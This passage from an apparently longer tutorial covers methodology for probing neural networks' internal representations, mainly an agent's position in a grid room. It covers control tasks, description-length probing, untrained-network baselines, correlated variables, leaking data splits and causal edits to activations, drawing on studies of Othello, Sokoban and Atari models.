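| Real columns shuffled among episodes at the same time step | The time, and where the agent usually is by then | Information about this particular episode |

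Labels tied to views are the closest equivalent to Hewitt and Liang's labels for words, but they need an environment with a fair number of different views that recur. In the middle of a bare room, the agent's view is always the same, so all cases would share one label and any probe would score 100%. Camera images hardly ever recur exactly, so the researcher would have to group similar images first.

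If the researcher assigns each episode one random label and splits the data by episode, a probe should do no better than chance on the test set, because it was not trained on those episodes' labels. A higher score means that steps from the same episode are in both the training and test sets.

The two controls for time come from a study of language models, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (Mehrafarin and Konstas, 2026). They took activations from models that were reasoning step by step and inserted them, one at a time, into a run where the model had to answer immediately. They then trained a linear probe to predict from the activations whether the insertion would produce the right answer. Insertions from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting how far into the text an activation came from.

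In one control, Mehrafarin and Konstas gave every point in the text a fixed random label. In the other, they shuffled the real labels among activations from the same point, which kept the success rate there but removed the link between each label and its question. They measured AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5. Averaged over 25 tasks, the probe for the model LLaMA 3.1 8B scored 0.836 on the real labels, 0.615 on the random ones and 0.552 on the shuffled ones. Most of its performance therefore did not come from progress through the text. On one task, a probe for Qwen 2.5 7B scored 0.524 on the real labels, slightly below its score on the random ones.

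The shuffled control suits agents with strong habits. If an agent always sweeps east from the west wall, and a probe scores 60% on its real columns and 50% on shuffled ones, then the time step and the agent's typical route account for most of the score. A good way to shuffle is to pair up episodes and swap their full column records, cut to the length of the shorter episode, so that the labels change from step to step as smoothly as real ones do. Shuffling single steps would give unrelated labels to nearly identical neighbouring activations, which makes the control harder to learn for reasons unrelated to time.

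### Simple probes and powerful probes

Researchers disagree about whether a probe should be simple. Hewitt and Liang asked whether a good score shows that the network encodes a property or only that the probe has learned the task. Pimentel and colleagues called this a false dichotomy. Since a probe's loss bounds the information in the activations, the best-performing probe gives the tightest bound. They trained 50 MLP probes for each estimate and kept the one with the lowest validation loss. By this standard, the MLP probe in the example of the two walls is right, and the linear probe underestimates the information in the memory.

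Pimentel and colleagues also object to using selectivity to choose probes. The best solution to Hewitt and Liang's control task is a lookup table that returns the tag each word had in training and guesses the most common tag for new words. Maximising selectivity therefore favours probes that are bad at memorising, and Pimentel and colleagues see no reason to penalise memorising, since learning a language involves memorising words. The objection also applies to agents, because when a network has one unit per square, any probe has to memorise which units belong to which column.

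An advocate of simple probes can grant that the information is there and reply that the question is whether the position is in a form that the rest of the network could easily use, not how much information there is in total. Pimentel and colleagues accept that simple probes may reveal this structure, but they ask for a more rigorous definition of "ease of extraction", which they consider more complicated than counting a probe's layers. *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (2022) has the same tension between the amount of information and its form. It ranks probes by the tightness of their information estimates, but acknowledges that its real interest is how a network distributes the information among its units.

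A different criticism comes from Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*. They compared ordinary probes on the language model GPT-2 with a method that trains no classifier. It trains a set of vectors, placed before the text, that get GPT-2 itself to output the label. They tried each method on the trained model and on a copy with random weights:

| Method | Trained: real tags | Trained: random tags | Selectivity | Random weights: real tags | Random weights: random tags |
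|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.28% | 74.48% | 19.80 | 13.14% | 7.66% |
| MLP probe | 94.01% | 69.58% | 24.43 | 47.89% | 45.71% |
| Linear probe | 89.56% | 48.75% | 40.81 | 38.84% | 35.76% |

On the network with random weights, prompting barely beats the 12.58% accuracy of always choosing the most common tag, while the other probes do far better. This suggests that prompting learns little by itself, although its selectivity on the trained model, the lowest of the three methods, would imply that it learns the most. All three methods are also less accurate on the random tags when the network's weights are random. Li and colleagues conclude that a control score depends on the network as well as the probe, contrary to Hewitt and Liang's claim that only the probe can learn a control task.

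This is a strong objection to grading probes by selectivity alone. It is a weaker objection to Hewitt and Liang's comparison of layers, which relied on the same dependence. The random-network test doesn't isolate capacity any better. The trained vectors work by altering the computation inside GPT-2, and Li and colleagues suggest that noise in a random network may prevent this. Prompting could then fail on a random network even if it had plenty of capacity of its own.

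In their survey of interpretability research, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recommend reporting control tasks and using the least expressive probe unless there is a reason for a larger one. They distinguish a property that is "encoded in" the activations from one that is merely "computable from" them. The agent's column, for example, is only computable from activations that store $s$ and $d$ rather than the column itself. They also warn that a very flexible probe might construct a property out of noise, a risk they attribute to small test sets. Noise cannot keep predicting the agent's column across many independent test episodes, so the risk is greater when thousands of test steps come from only a few episodes.

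### Counting the cost of the probe

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed a measure that doesn't require deciding what size the probe should be. In their setup, a sender has the activations and the agent's column at every step, and a receiver has only the activations. The sender wants to transmit the columns in as few bits as possible. A good probe shortens the message, but the receiver needs the probe too, so the bits that encode it also count towards the total. This total, the description length, is small only if a probe that takes few bits to encode predicts the columns well.

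Voita and Titov give two ways to compute it. The variational code charges directly for the probe's weights, and charges less for weights that need little precision. The online code never sends the probe. The sender transmits a first block of $t_1$ labels without any prediction, at $\log_2 K$ bits each for $K$ classes. Both parties then train the same probe on that block, use it to encode the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue to the end:

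$$L_{\text{online}} = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \sum_{j=t_i+1}^{t_{i+1}} \log_2 q_{\theta_i}(x_j \mid \mathbf{h}_j).$$

Here $t_1, \ldots, t_S$ mark the ends of the blocks and $q_{\theta_i}$ is the probe trained on the first $t_i$ cases. A property that takes many examples to learn gets a long code, even if the final probe is highly accurate.

Suppose a researcher has 200,000 cases, each labeled with one of 11 columns, so that sending the labels without a probe takes 692,000 bits. For one agent, the probe reaches a loss of 1.5 bits per case after 2,000 cases, and the total is about 304,000 bits. For another, the probe learns nothing until it has 100,000 cases and then reaches the same loss, for a total of about 496,000 bits. If both parties had started with the final probe, each message would have taken 300,000 bits, so learning the probe added about 4,000 bits for the first agent and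 196,000 for the second.

On ELMo, description length distinguished real tags from random ones where accuracy did not. At the bottom layer, which gives each word a fixed vector, a large MLP probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%), but the random tags took 267,000 bits to encode and the real ones 163,000. Across ten probe settings at this layer, accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight, but description length was shorter for the real tags in all ten. At the next layer up, the random tags took 470,000 bits and the real ones 85,000. The variational code also prunes units that the probe does not need. At that same ELMo layer, a probe that started with two hidden layers of 1,000 units kept 55 and 35 units for the real tags, and 272 and 260 for the random ones.

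Researchers still use description-length probes, for example in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026).

When a probe is trained to predict an agent's position, each block of data should consist of whole episodes. Otherwise a block can end mid-episode, and the next block then begins with near-copies of cases the probe has just trained on. Voita and Titov's first block was 0.1% of the data, which in a set of 200,000 steps is 200 steps and may be less than one episode. Description length, like selectivity, also depends on how the network encodes position. In a network with one unit per square, a column corresponds to a set of 11 units, and so does a random label that covers 11 squares. If the agent visits all squares equally often, the column and the random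 label are equally hard to learn, and their description lengths are about the same.

### When an MLP probe beats a linear one

If an MLP probe does better than a linear probe on held-out episodes, and both are well trained, the activations contain information about position that no linear probe can decode. This gap can arise without an intricate nonlinear code for the agent's column. In the example of the two walls, a linear probe fails on the column but decodes both $s$ and $d$ perfectly. A researcher who finds a gap can look for similar variables that a linear probe can decode separately and that together determine the position.

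The gap also does not rule out that the network uses the information. A policy that scores its moves with one linear layer cannot multiply $s$ by $d$ in that layer, but an LSTM's gates multiply numbers at every step, so the network could combine the two later.

If a linear probe and an MLP probe score equally well, position is linearly readable, but the agent could encode it with one unit per square or with two smooth coordinates. A linear probe can find every column from either encoding. Training it on random labels for the squares would distinguish the two, since it can learn those labels only if each square has its own unit. The same control would help to interpret the results from the NetHack rooms, where the MLP probes outscored the linear probes by at most 7.5 points.

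Training probes of several sizes is more informative than comparing one linear probe with one large MLP. Three hidden units are enough to combine $s$ and $d$, while learning 121 arbitrary labels from two smooth coordinates takes many more. If accuracy on the real columns levels off at a small size while accuracy on the control labels keeps rising, the extra units mostly add capacity to memorise. In Hewitt and Liang's experiment, cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and by 12.2 points on the random ones.

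## Testing the network and the data: untrained networks, correlated features and leaking splits

A control task measures what a probe can learn by itself, but a probe that passes it may still score well for reasons other than a learned representation of position. A network with random weights can preserve much of the position information in its input. Time, the last move and several other variables also correlate with position, and the test data can contain near-copies of training cases.

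### What an untrained network already provides

Running the same probe on an untrained network is the most direct way to find out what training added. Luo, Mok and Love (2024), in *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*, did this with networks designed to recognise objects in photographs. They moved a camera through a virtual laboratory, over a square area 2 units wide, and took 24 views at each of 289 grid points. They fed each view to the network separately, so it had no memory and no record of movement. They then fitted linear regressions to predict the camera's coordinates, heading and distance to the nearest wall from the activations, and tested the regressions on locations left out of the fitting.

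Errors are given as a share of the area's width, so an error of 0.05 means 0.1 units in an area 2 units wide. Two baselines ignored the image, one guessing a random location and the other always guessing the centre. If the error is the straight-line distance, their average errors would be a little over 0.5 and about 0.4. The regressions beat both baselines on every layer of two convolutional networks (VGG-16 and ResNet-50) and a vision transformer, with both trained and random weights. Errors were higher for the untrained VGG-16 than for the trained one, but still low.

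Random layers can support this because they roughly preserve similarity. Views from neighbouring points look alike, so their activations are also similar, and a regression can interpolate between the points it trained on. The dense grid made interpolation easy. When 30% of the locations were in the training data, about three quarters of the others had a training location right next to them. A method that only matched each view to the nearest training location would be off by about 7% of the width.

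Luo and colleagues also looked for units that behave like the brain's "spatial" cells, such as place cells, which fire mostly when an animal is in one part of its surroundings. Many units met the usual criteria, even in untrained networks. Removing the units that best met these criteria and refitting the regressions hardly changed the errors, and removing the same number of random units had a similar effect. Removing the units with the largest regression weights increased the errors more, although location could still be decoded after a large share of them were removed. A unit that is active only in one corner of a room is therefore weak evidence that a network learned to navigate.

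The journal eLife published the preprint *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition* together with its reviews, and called the findings important but the direct evidence for the conclusion incomplete. One reviewer pointed out that the walls around the test area had distinctive oriented patterns, which might let simple visual filters identify each view. Another was unsurprised that many weakly tuned units together reveal position, and wrote that decoding does not measure spatial cognition. Measuring that would require a network that navigates, and a test of whether it still can without its tuned units. The same reviewer argued that a null model proves little until someone shows that the real data do no better than the model.

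Luo and colleagues replied that they had meant their networks as such a null hypothesis, not as a model of the brain. They answered the complaint that fitting a decoder turns an object recogniser into a spatial system by saying that decoding also worked on untrained networks. That answer doesn't help much, because with an untrained network only the decoder has learned anything.

The objections weaken the paper's claims about brains more than its value as a warning about probes. The quantitative comparison the reviewer wanted is also much easier with an artificial agent, since a researcher can run the same probe on the trained network and an untrained copy. A regression on the raw pixels would also be useful, because without it nobody can tell whether the random layers made location easier to decode or only preserved information already in the pixels.

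### How much training adds in Atari games

Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*, included an untrained network in an early benchmark for probes. They read the true values of up to 41 variables per game from the memory of 22 Atari games, then trained linear classifiers to predict them from a network's encoding of the screen. Each classifier had 35,000 training frames and 10,000 test frames. The score is F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. These are averages over all games, with frames from an agent that moved at random:

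| Network that encodes the screen | All variables | Agent's location |
|---|---|---|
| None (always guess the most common value) | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| Random weights | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| Trained to compress and reconstruct the screen (VAE) | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Trained to predict the next screen's pixels | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Trained to recognise encodings of later frames (CPC) | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| Trained to match patches of consecutive frames (ST-DIM) | 0.68 | 0.58 |
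| Trained on the true values | 0.82 | 0.81 |

ST-DIM, the method Anand and colleagues proposed, scores 0.46 higher than the constant guess on the agent's location. The random network accounts for 0.19 of that, so training contributed a little over half.

The untrained baseline also varies widely between games. Averaged over all types of variables, it is 0.68 in Montezuma's Revenge, close to ST-DIM's 0.78, but only 0.17 in Pong, where ST-DIM scores 0.81. Researchers therefore need to measure the baseline in each environment they study. Training can also lower the score. In Freeway, the network trained on reconstruction scored 0.01 and the untrained one 0.50. A trained agent that scores below its untrained copy may likewise have discarded position information it didn't need.

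### Why a random recurrent network remembers

The networks in both studies process single images. An agent with a recurrent memory raises a further problem, because random weights also retain some of the past. In a simple recurrent network, the new state is

$$\mathbf{h}_t = \tanh(W\mathbf{h}_{t-1} + U\mathbf{o}_t),$$

where $\mathbf{o}_t$ is the observation and $W$ and $U$ are matrices of weights. For small activations, tanh changes almost nothing, and unrolling the formula gives

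$$\mathbf{h}_t \approx U\mathbf{o}_t + WU\mathbf{o}_{t-1} + W^2U\mathbf{o}_{t-2} + \cdots$$

Each past observation contributes its own term. If $W$ shrinks the state by 10% per step, an observation from 10 steps ago still has 35% of its original strength, and one from 50 steps ago has 0.5%. With hundreds of units and simple observations, a linear probe can separate many of these terms. Reservoir computing uses this effect by leaving the recurrent weights random and training only the readout.

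Suppose an untrained network of this kind receives the observations of an agent that touched the west wall five steps ago and has since walked east over bare floor. The trace of the wall in the activations has faded by a known amount, so a probe can decode how long ago the contact was. If the agent usually walks straight after touching a wall, the probe can learn to convert that time into the agent's column. Its accuracy then comes mostly from the agent's habits and the probe's own training.

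An untrained LSTM's initialisation determines how quickly it forgets its inputs. At every step, the LSTM multiplies each number in its cell state by a forget gate between 0 and 1. With small random weights and no constant term, the gates are near 0.5, and about 0.1% of an input is left after 10 steps. Many programmers set the constant to 1, which puts the gates near 0.73 and leaves about 4%. The untrained baseline should therefore use the agent's own weights from before training, and repeating it with several random initialisations would show how much its results vary.

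The untrained network also needs the same inputs as the trained one. If it chose its own actions, it would visit different places, and the two scores would come from different data. Wijmans and colleagues avoided this by moving their untrained network along the trained agent's paths.

### Variables that go with position

Even when training accounts for a probe's high score, the network may have learned something other than position. Several other variables predict an agent's position, and most are either more useful to the agent than position or certain to be in its activations anyway.

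The *current view* is the most obvious correlated feature. The basic check is an observation-only baseline, which trains the same probe on the raw input. This baseline can be too weak for camera images, because a linear probe can extract little from pixels even when they clearly show the location. A convolutional probe on the image, or a trained agent without memory like the one Mirowski and colleagues used, is a stricter test. A cleaner solution is to score the probe only where the current view doesn't reveal the position, as Immertreu and colleagues did by excluding the squares near the walls.

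*Time since the start* matters when the agent has a routine. The agent described earlier walks to the north-west corner and sweeps the room in strips. From the corner onward, the number of steps determines both coordinates exactly, so a probe could get a perfect position score by reading a step counter in the agent's memory. Time can also be easier to decode than position. In the Atari game Boxing, which shows the remaining time on screen, Anand and colleagues decoded the clock from the CPC network with an F1 of 0.79, compared with 0.19 for the player's horizontal position and 0.04 for the vertical position.

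To tell whether a probe decodes position or elapsed time, the researcher needs test data in which position can't be predicted from the time step. The sweeping agent's own episodes contain no such data once it has reached the corner, so the researcher has to record some elsewhere, for example in a wider room. If the agent receives its own velocity as an input, the researcher can instead hold it still for 20 steps. If the decoded column keeps moving east during those steps, the probe is decoding elapsed time.

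The *last action* is less obvious but can be nearly as informative. With a 3 by 3 view and strips three squares apart, the sweeping agent travels east along rows 2, 8 and 14 and west along rows 5 and 11. A probe that used only the direction of travel would identify the right row 40% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing among the five rows. To rule this out, the researcher can score eastward and westward steps separately, or choose test data in which the agent arrives at each square equally often from each side. The *next* action needs the same control, since the policy computes it from the activations that the probe reads.

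*Distance to the goal* is in the activations of any agent that receives the goal's coordinates and has learned to use them. If the goal never moves, distance and position are tightly linked. Moving the goal at random between episodes weakens this link but doesn't remove it. In a room 15 squares wide, a random goal is on average 7 columns away from an agent in an edge column and 3.7 columns away from an agent in the middle column, so distance still helps distinguish the middle from the edges. The test data should therefore include visits to each column with the goal both near and far.

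*Predicted reward* could give a probe a rough guide to position. PPO and A3C both train a second output, called the critic, to predict the discounted sum of future rewards, and it usually shares most of its network with the policy. If reaching a fixed goal earns 1 point and the discount factor is 0.99, the correct prediction is about 0.90 from 10 steps away and 0.82 from 20. The prediction is the same 10 steps east of the goal as 10 steps west, so a probe that distinguishes those two squares must be using other information.

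### Measuring the gain over a correlate

Perfectly balanced data are rarely available, especially when there are several correlates. Hewitt and colleagues' conditional probing controls for the correlates together by measuring how much a probe improves over a baseline when it also receives the activations. The baseline's inputs can include the current view, the step number, the last action and the critic's output.

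The baseline probe should be as flexible as the data allow. The sweeping agent's column zigzags as the step number rises, so a linear probe on the step number would predict the column badly. Activations that only encoded the step number in a more convenient form would then appear to carry position information beyond the step number.

*Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams* (Sun and Kazakov, 2026) studies an agent built on the language model Qwen3-32B. The agent handles simulated customer-service requests by making tool calls, which are structured requests to outside software. The probe receives activations from two calls and predicts whether the earlier call's output supplied an argument of the later one. In this study "position" means a call's place in the sequence, which is correlated with the probe's target but is not the target itself. An agent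 typically looks up a customer, then an order, then changes the order, so many of the dependencies can be predicted from the sequence alone.

Their data consist of 1,129 pairs of calls from 105 runs, and the score is AUROC, where guessing gives 0.5:

| Input to the probe | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Random-weight network, input layer only | 0.533 |
| Random-weight network, all 65 layers | 0.733 |
| Random-weight network, seven layers | 0.755 |
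| Five ordering features, such as the distance between the calls | 0.792 |
| Names of the tools and the distance between the calls | 0.823 |
| Overlapping text, names of the tools and ordering features | 0.830 |
| Trained network, seven layers | 0.869 |
| Trained network, seven layers, and ordering features | 0.869 |

The trained network's 0.869 appears to be a large improvement on guessing, and it is 0.114 higher than the best random-weight variant. Five numbers that involve no network also beat every random-weight variant, and the activations add 0.0775 over them (95% confidence interval 0.032 to 0.127). The gain falls to 0.041 over the stronger baseline, which includes the tools' names. Any such gain depends on which correlates the researcher included, and a longer list might have reduced it further.

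Sun and Kazakov trace the random network's score to its position encoding, which marks each token's place in the text. The untrained network was therefore passing on a correlate, so an untrained-network baseline and a correlate baseline are not independent checks. They also trained a nonlinear probe on the five ordering features, and it scored 0.781, no better than the linear one. This makes it unlikely that the activations helped only by combining those features nonlinearly.

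Adding the random network's activations to the ordering features lowered the score from 0.792 to 0.738. With 10,240 extra inputs and about a thousand cases, the probe overfits. The trained network's activations add just as many inputs, so the true gain may be larger than 0.0775.

A gain near zero is also ambiguous, because a correlate that nearly determines the target leaves little for the activations to add, whatever the network represents. When Sun and Kazakov probed for indirect dependencies, which run through an intermediate call, the activations added about 0.155 in the customer-service data. The activations added nothing on TaskBench, where the model plans all its calls at once and the ordering features alone score 0.891. Conditional probing on the sweeping agent's ordinary episodes would also show almost no gain, even if the agent kept an exact record of its column.

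### Uneven occupancy

Even a moderate preference by the agent for one column raises the occupancy baseline well above uniform chance. Suppose an agent spends 35% of its steps in one of 11 columns and divides the rest evenly among the others. Uniform chance is 9.1%, but a probe that always names that column is right 35% of the time.

Suppose a trained probe scores 45% on this agent. That is five times uniform chance but only 10 points above the occupancy baseline. If the probe is right on 90% of the steps in the favourite column, it can be right on only 21% of the steps elsewhere. Balanced accuracy, here the average over the 11 columns, reflects this difference and is only 27%. A probe that was right 45% of the time in every column would have a balanced accuracy of 45%, and a constant guess always gets 9.1%.

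Balanced accuracy can be noisy when some columns are rare. A column with 0.5% of 30,000 test steps has only 150, perhaps from a dozen visits, yet it counts for one eleventh of the score. Reporting balanced accuracy, ordinary accuracy and the occupancy baseline together avoids most misreadings. Anand and colleagues included the constant guess and dropped variables that hardly varied, but the constant guess still scored an F1 of 0.33 in Bowling and 0.01 in Boxing. An F1 of 0.4 would therefore be poor in Bowling but impressive in Boxing.

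If the agent's favourite column changes in the course of an episode, the baseline should name the most visited column for each time step.

### Neighbouring frames and leaking splits

All of these comparisons assume that the test cases are new. If a researcher randomly assigns 80% of steps to training and 20% to testing, 96% of the test steps have an immediate neighbour in the training data, and that neighbour is usually a near-copy.

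If an agent moves in all four directions equally often, half of its moves leave its column unchanged. A probe could therefore get about half of the test columns right by identifying the episode and step, then copying the column from the training step just before or after. The activations would only need to identify the episode and step, for instance through the goal's coordinates and a clock, without encoding position. Larger probes can memorise more steps, so a leak raises the scores of MLP probes most, which can be mistaken for evidence of a nonlinear code for position.

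Splitting the data by episode prevents this. Sun and Kazakov went further by holding out one of their 105 runs at a time and training the probe on the other 104. They rejected finer splits because these leak context from the same run.

The same dependence between steps affects error bars. Suppose a probe is right on 60% of 30,000 test steps from 100 episodes. Treating the steps as independent gives a standard error of 0.3 percentage points. If the accuracy varies between episodes with a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error is about 2 points. Sun and Kazakov computed their confidence intervals by resampling entire runs, which accounts for this dependence.

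Splitting by episode can still leak information between the training and test sets. Episodes of an Atari game often begin with identical frames, so Anand and colleagues made sure that no frame was in both sets. Removing exact duplicates still leaves frames that differ by a few pixels. If every episode takes place in the same maze, the test data contain new routes past familiar landmarks, and the probe may have learned to recognize the activations each landmark produces.

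Testing the probe in layouts absent from its training data is stricter, and it requires coordinates that mean the same thing in every layout, such as displacement from the start. A researcher with only one layout can hold out a region instead. This requires a regression probe, because a classifier cannot learn to predict a column that was missing from its training data. The held-out region should be large, so that the probe has to extrapolate far beyond its training locations. In the study by Luo and colleagues, the test locations were scattered among the training locations, so the regressions never had to do this.

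### Balanced cues and disjoint episodes

In *ALER*, Shchendrigin, Cherepanov and colleagues (2026) combine several of these precautions in one experiment. Their agent has an LSTM and an additional memory with separate slots. It walks through a series of corridors, each beginning with a cue to turn left or right at the end. They tested whether the agent's memory still contained the *previous* corridor's cue when the agent reached the next junction. The same design applies directly to decoding position, although the target here is a cue.

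They first trained a version of the agent without its usual coordinate input. They then recorded 128 new episodes for each of three trained agents, used three quarters of the episodes to train the probes and the rest to test them, and scored the probes by balanced accuracy. They kept only the first observation at each junction so that long waits there would not fill the data with near-copies.

The obvious correlate to rule out was the current cue, because a probe could infer the previous cue from it if left cues followed right cues more often than chance. Shchendrigin and colleagues therefore balanced the four possible pairs of cues, separately in the training and test data. They also fitted one probe for cases where the current cue was left and another for cases where it was right, so the current cue was constant for each probe and could not be used to infer the previous one.

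In 50-step corridors, these probes decoded the previous cue from the LSTM's hidden state with 0.99 accuracy. When the researchers shuffled the previous cues among cases with the same current cue, accuracy fell to 0.48, about chance. An untrained LSTM with forget gates near 0.5 probably wouldn't carry this information, since it would retain less than a trillionth of a signal from 50 steps earlier.

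They also checked whether the code for the current cue depended on the corridor's length, by fitting probes in corridors of length 20 and applying the frozen probes in corridors of length 50. Probes on the hidden state still scored 0.95. The equivalent test for position would be to fit a column probe in one room and apply it, unchanged, in a larger one.

To apply the whole design to an agent in a room, a researcher would probe for the agent's column while holding fixed a correlated feature, the agent's last action. Each column would need equal numbers of eastward and westward arrivals in both the training and test episodes, and the researcher would train a separate probe for each direction.

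The experiment also shows that activations can retain information that is no longer useful. After the agent has entered a new corridor, a linear probe can recover the previous cue almost perfectly, even though that cue has no bearing on the correct turn.

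## Intervening on the decoded position

A decoded position may be irrelevant to the agent's next move, as the previous cue was in the corridors of Shchendrigin and colleagues. To test this, a researcher can change the activations to encode a different position, then observe whether the agent moves as if it were there.

### Why a network may not use what a probe can decode

In the simplest design, a policy computes its scores for the four moves as $V\mathbf{h}$, where $\mathbf{h}$ is the hidden state and $V$ has one row of weights per move. If the hidden state has 512 numbers, it can change in at least 508 independent directions without affecting any of the four scores. A probe may decode the agent's column from any of those directions. An LSTM also computes its next state from $\mathbf{h}$, so this information can still influence later moves, and a researcher has to follow the agent for more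 than one step after an edit.

In agents trained with PPO or A3C, the critic may use the agent's column even if the policy does not. Changing the stored column will then change the predicted reward but not the moves.

### What the agent in the room should do

The agent in the NetHack room has to search for its staircase, so this test needs a version of the task in which the staircase never moves. Suppose the staircase is always in column 8, and the agent is in column 6, five rows north of it, with no wall in view. A well-trained agent will make two moves east and five south, in some order.

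We now change only the stored column, from 6 to 9. If the agent uses the stored column, it should head for the staircase as if it were three squares further east than it is. It should move one square west and five south, ending in column 5, three squares west of the staircase. With other shifts, it should miss by the same number of squares as the shift, a pattern that general damage to the network would be unlikely to produce.

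The closest published experiments edit representations of a game board, planned moves, a remembered route or a ball on a screen, rather than the agent's own position. They use three kinds of edit.

*Erasing* removes the information. Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, use the simplest form. With $\hat{\mathbf{w}}$ as the probe's weight vector scaled to length 1, they compute

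$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - (\mathbf{h}\cdot\hat{\mathbf{w}})\,\hat{\mathbf{w}}.$$

The probe then gives the same output in every state. For a regression probe, $\hat{x} = \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h} + b$, that output is the constant $b$. If $b$ is 8, the edited activations still decode to column 8, and the agent may act as if it were always there. Testing a network's behaviour after such a removal is called amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) summarises that work as finding that how well a probe decodes a property need not correlate with how much the network's task depends on it.

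*Shifting* replaces the stored value with another. The smallest change that moves the decoded column three squares east is

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \frac{3}{\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert^2}\,\mathbf{w},$$

because $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h}'$ then equals $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h} + 3$. In an LSTM, the researcher has to edit the cell state as well as the hidden state. Otherwise a column stored in the cell state will survive the edit and return at the next step.

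*Swapping* replaces the activations with those the network produced in another state. This guarantees realistic activations, but it also changes the stored row, the time and anything else that differs between the two states. For the agent in the room, a good donor would be a state in column 9 that otherwise matches the original. Wijmans and colleagues used the same principle when they transplanted one agent's memory into a second agent.

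### Edits with a specific predicted result

Many later studies are modeled on an experiment with Othello, a board game in which players capture discs by enclosing them between two of their own. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model on 20 million randomly generated games, each written as a list of moves. The model never received the board or the rules, but its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time.

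MLP probes classified each tile of the board as black, white or empty with an error of 1.7% at the best layer, compared with about 26% on an untrained network. Li and colleagues then picked one disc and changed the activations until the probe reported the opposite colour. They used gradient descent, but adjusted the activations and kept the probe fixed:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - \alpha\,\frac{\partial L(\mathbf{h}, B')}{\partial \mathbf{h}},$$

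where $B'$ is the altered board, $L$ is the probe's loss on that board and $\alpha$ is the step size. They repeated the edit at every layer from a chosen one onward, because later layers also draw on activations from earlier moves, which still encode the original board.

Flipping a disc changes which moves are legal. If $N$ moves were legal on the altered board, the researchers took the network's $N$ most probable moves and counted the illegal moves included and the legal moves left out. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) reports an average of 2.72 errors without an edit and 0.12 with one, over 1,000 test cases. The edits worked even for boards that no legal game can reach.

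Nanda and colleagues also found a simpler edit that uses linear probes. Probes trained to classify discs as black or white had reached only about 75% accuracy, which suggested a nonlinear code. When the researchers instead trained probes to predict whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, accuracy rose to 99.6%. Adding the probe's vector for "mine" or "yours" to the activations at each layer flipped a disc with 0.10 errors on average. Adding the vector for "empty" removed a disc with 0.02 errors, compared with 2.73 without an edit.

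These experiments compare the edited network with the unedited one, but not with a network given a random edit of the same size. The missing control matters less than usual because a random edit is very unlikely to produce exactly the legal moves for a particular altered board. The experiments are therefore strong evidence that the network uses the encoded board, whether or not that makes the board a world model.

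The network may not rely only on the board to find legal moves. From about the middle of the game, it sometimes had the right moves at an earlier layer than the one where the probes recovered the whole board, and this happened more often towards the end. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler rules may be enough when few tiles are empty. Flipping a disc still worked in 1,000 end games, with 0.112 errors on average, so the network apparently uses the board late in the game too. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) tested Othello networks with as few as one layer and found that they used the linear board information only in certain layers and at certain game lengths. An agent might likewise use its stored column in the middle of a room but ignore it beside a wall, so an average over all situations could hide the effect.

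*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to a reinforcement-learning agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8-by-8 grid. Each of the agent's three recurrent layers stores 32 numbers per square. Linear probes on these numbers predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto each square, if at all, and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Each probe had only 160 weights, and similar probes on the raw board did far worse.

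The probes decoded planned moves, not the agent's position, which this agent receives at every step as part of the board. If the position were edited in the agent's activations, the edit might last only until the next observation.

To test whether they could change the agent's plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the activations for squares on the short route, and a vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. The routes were for the agent in half of the levels and for a box in the other half. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they used vectors from untrained probes, scaled to a similar length.

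| Edited route | Layer | Success with probe vectors | Success with random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's | 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% |
| Agent's | 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% |
| Agent's | 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's | 1 | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Box's | 2 | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Box's | 3 | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random vectors often worked too, presumably because many kinds of disturbance on the short route can keep the agent off it. In layer 1 of the box levels, the probe's vectors beat the random ones by only 25 points. Each figure is an average over five sets of vectors, and for the agent's route the random sets had standard deviations of 33 to 38 points, so some worked much more often than others. Even so, the gaps of 71 and 76 points in layer 3 are hard to explain by damage. The researchers also used edits to guide the agent through levels it normally failed, a test in which damage should not help, and they report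 that the results support the same conclusion.

### Edits that measure only the amount of change

*What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) reports a causal test with a much less specific outcome. It studies IRIS and DIAMOND, two networks that are not agents but simulators, trained to predict the next screen of an Atari game. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks, linear probes on IRIS decoded the ball's horizontal position with an $R^2$ of 0.85 and the paddle's with an $R^2$ above 0.99.

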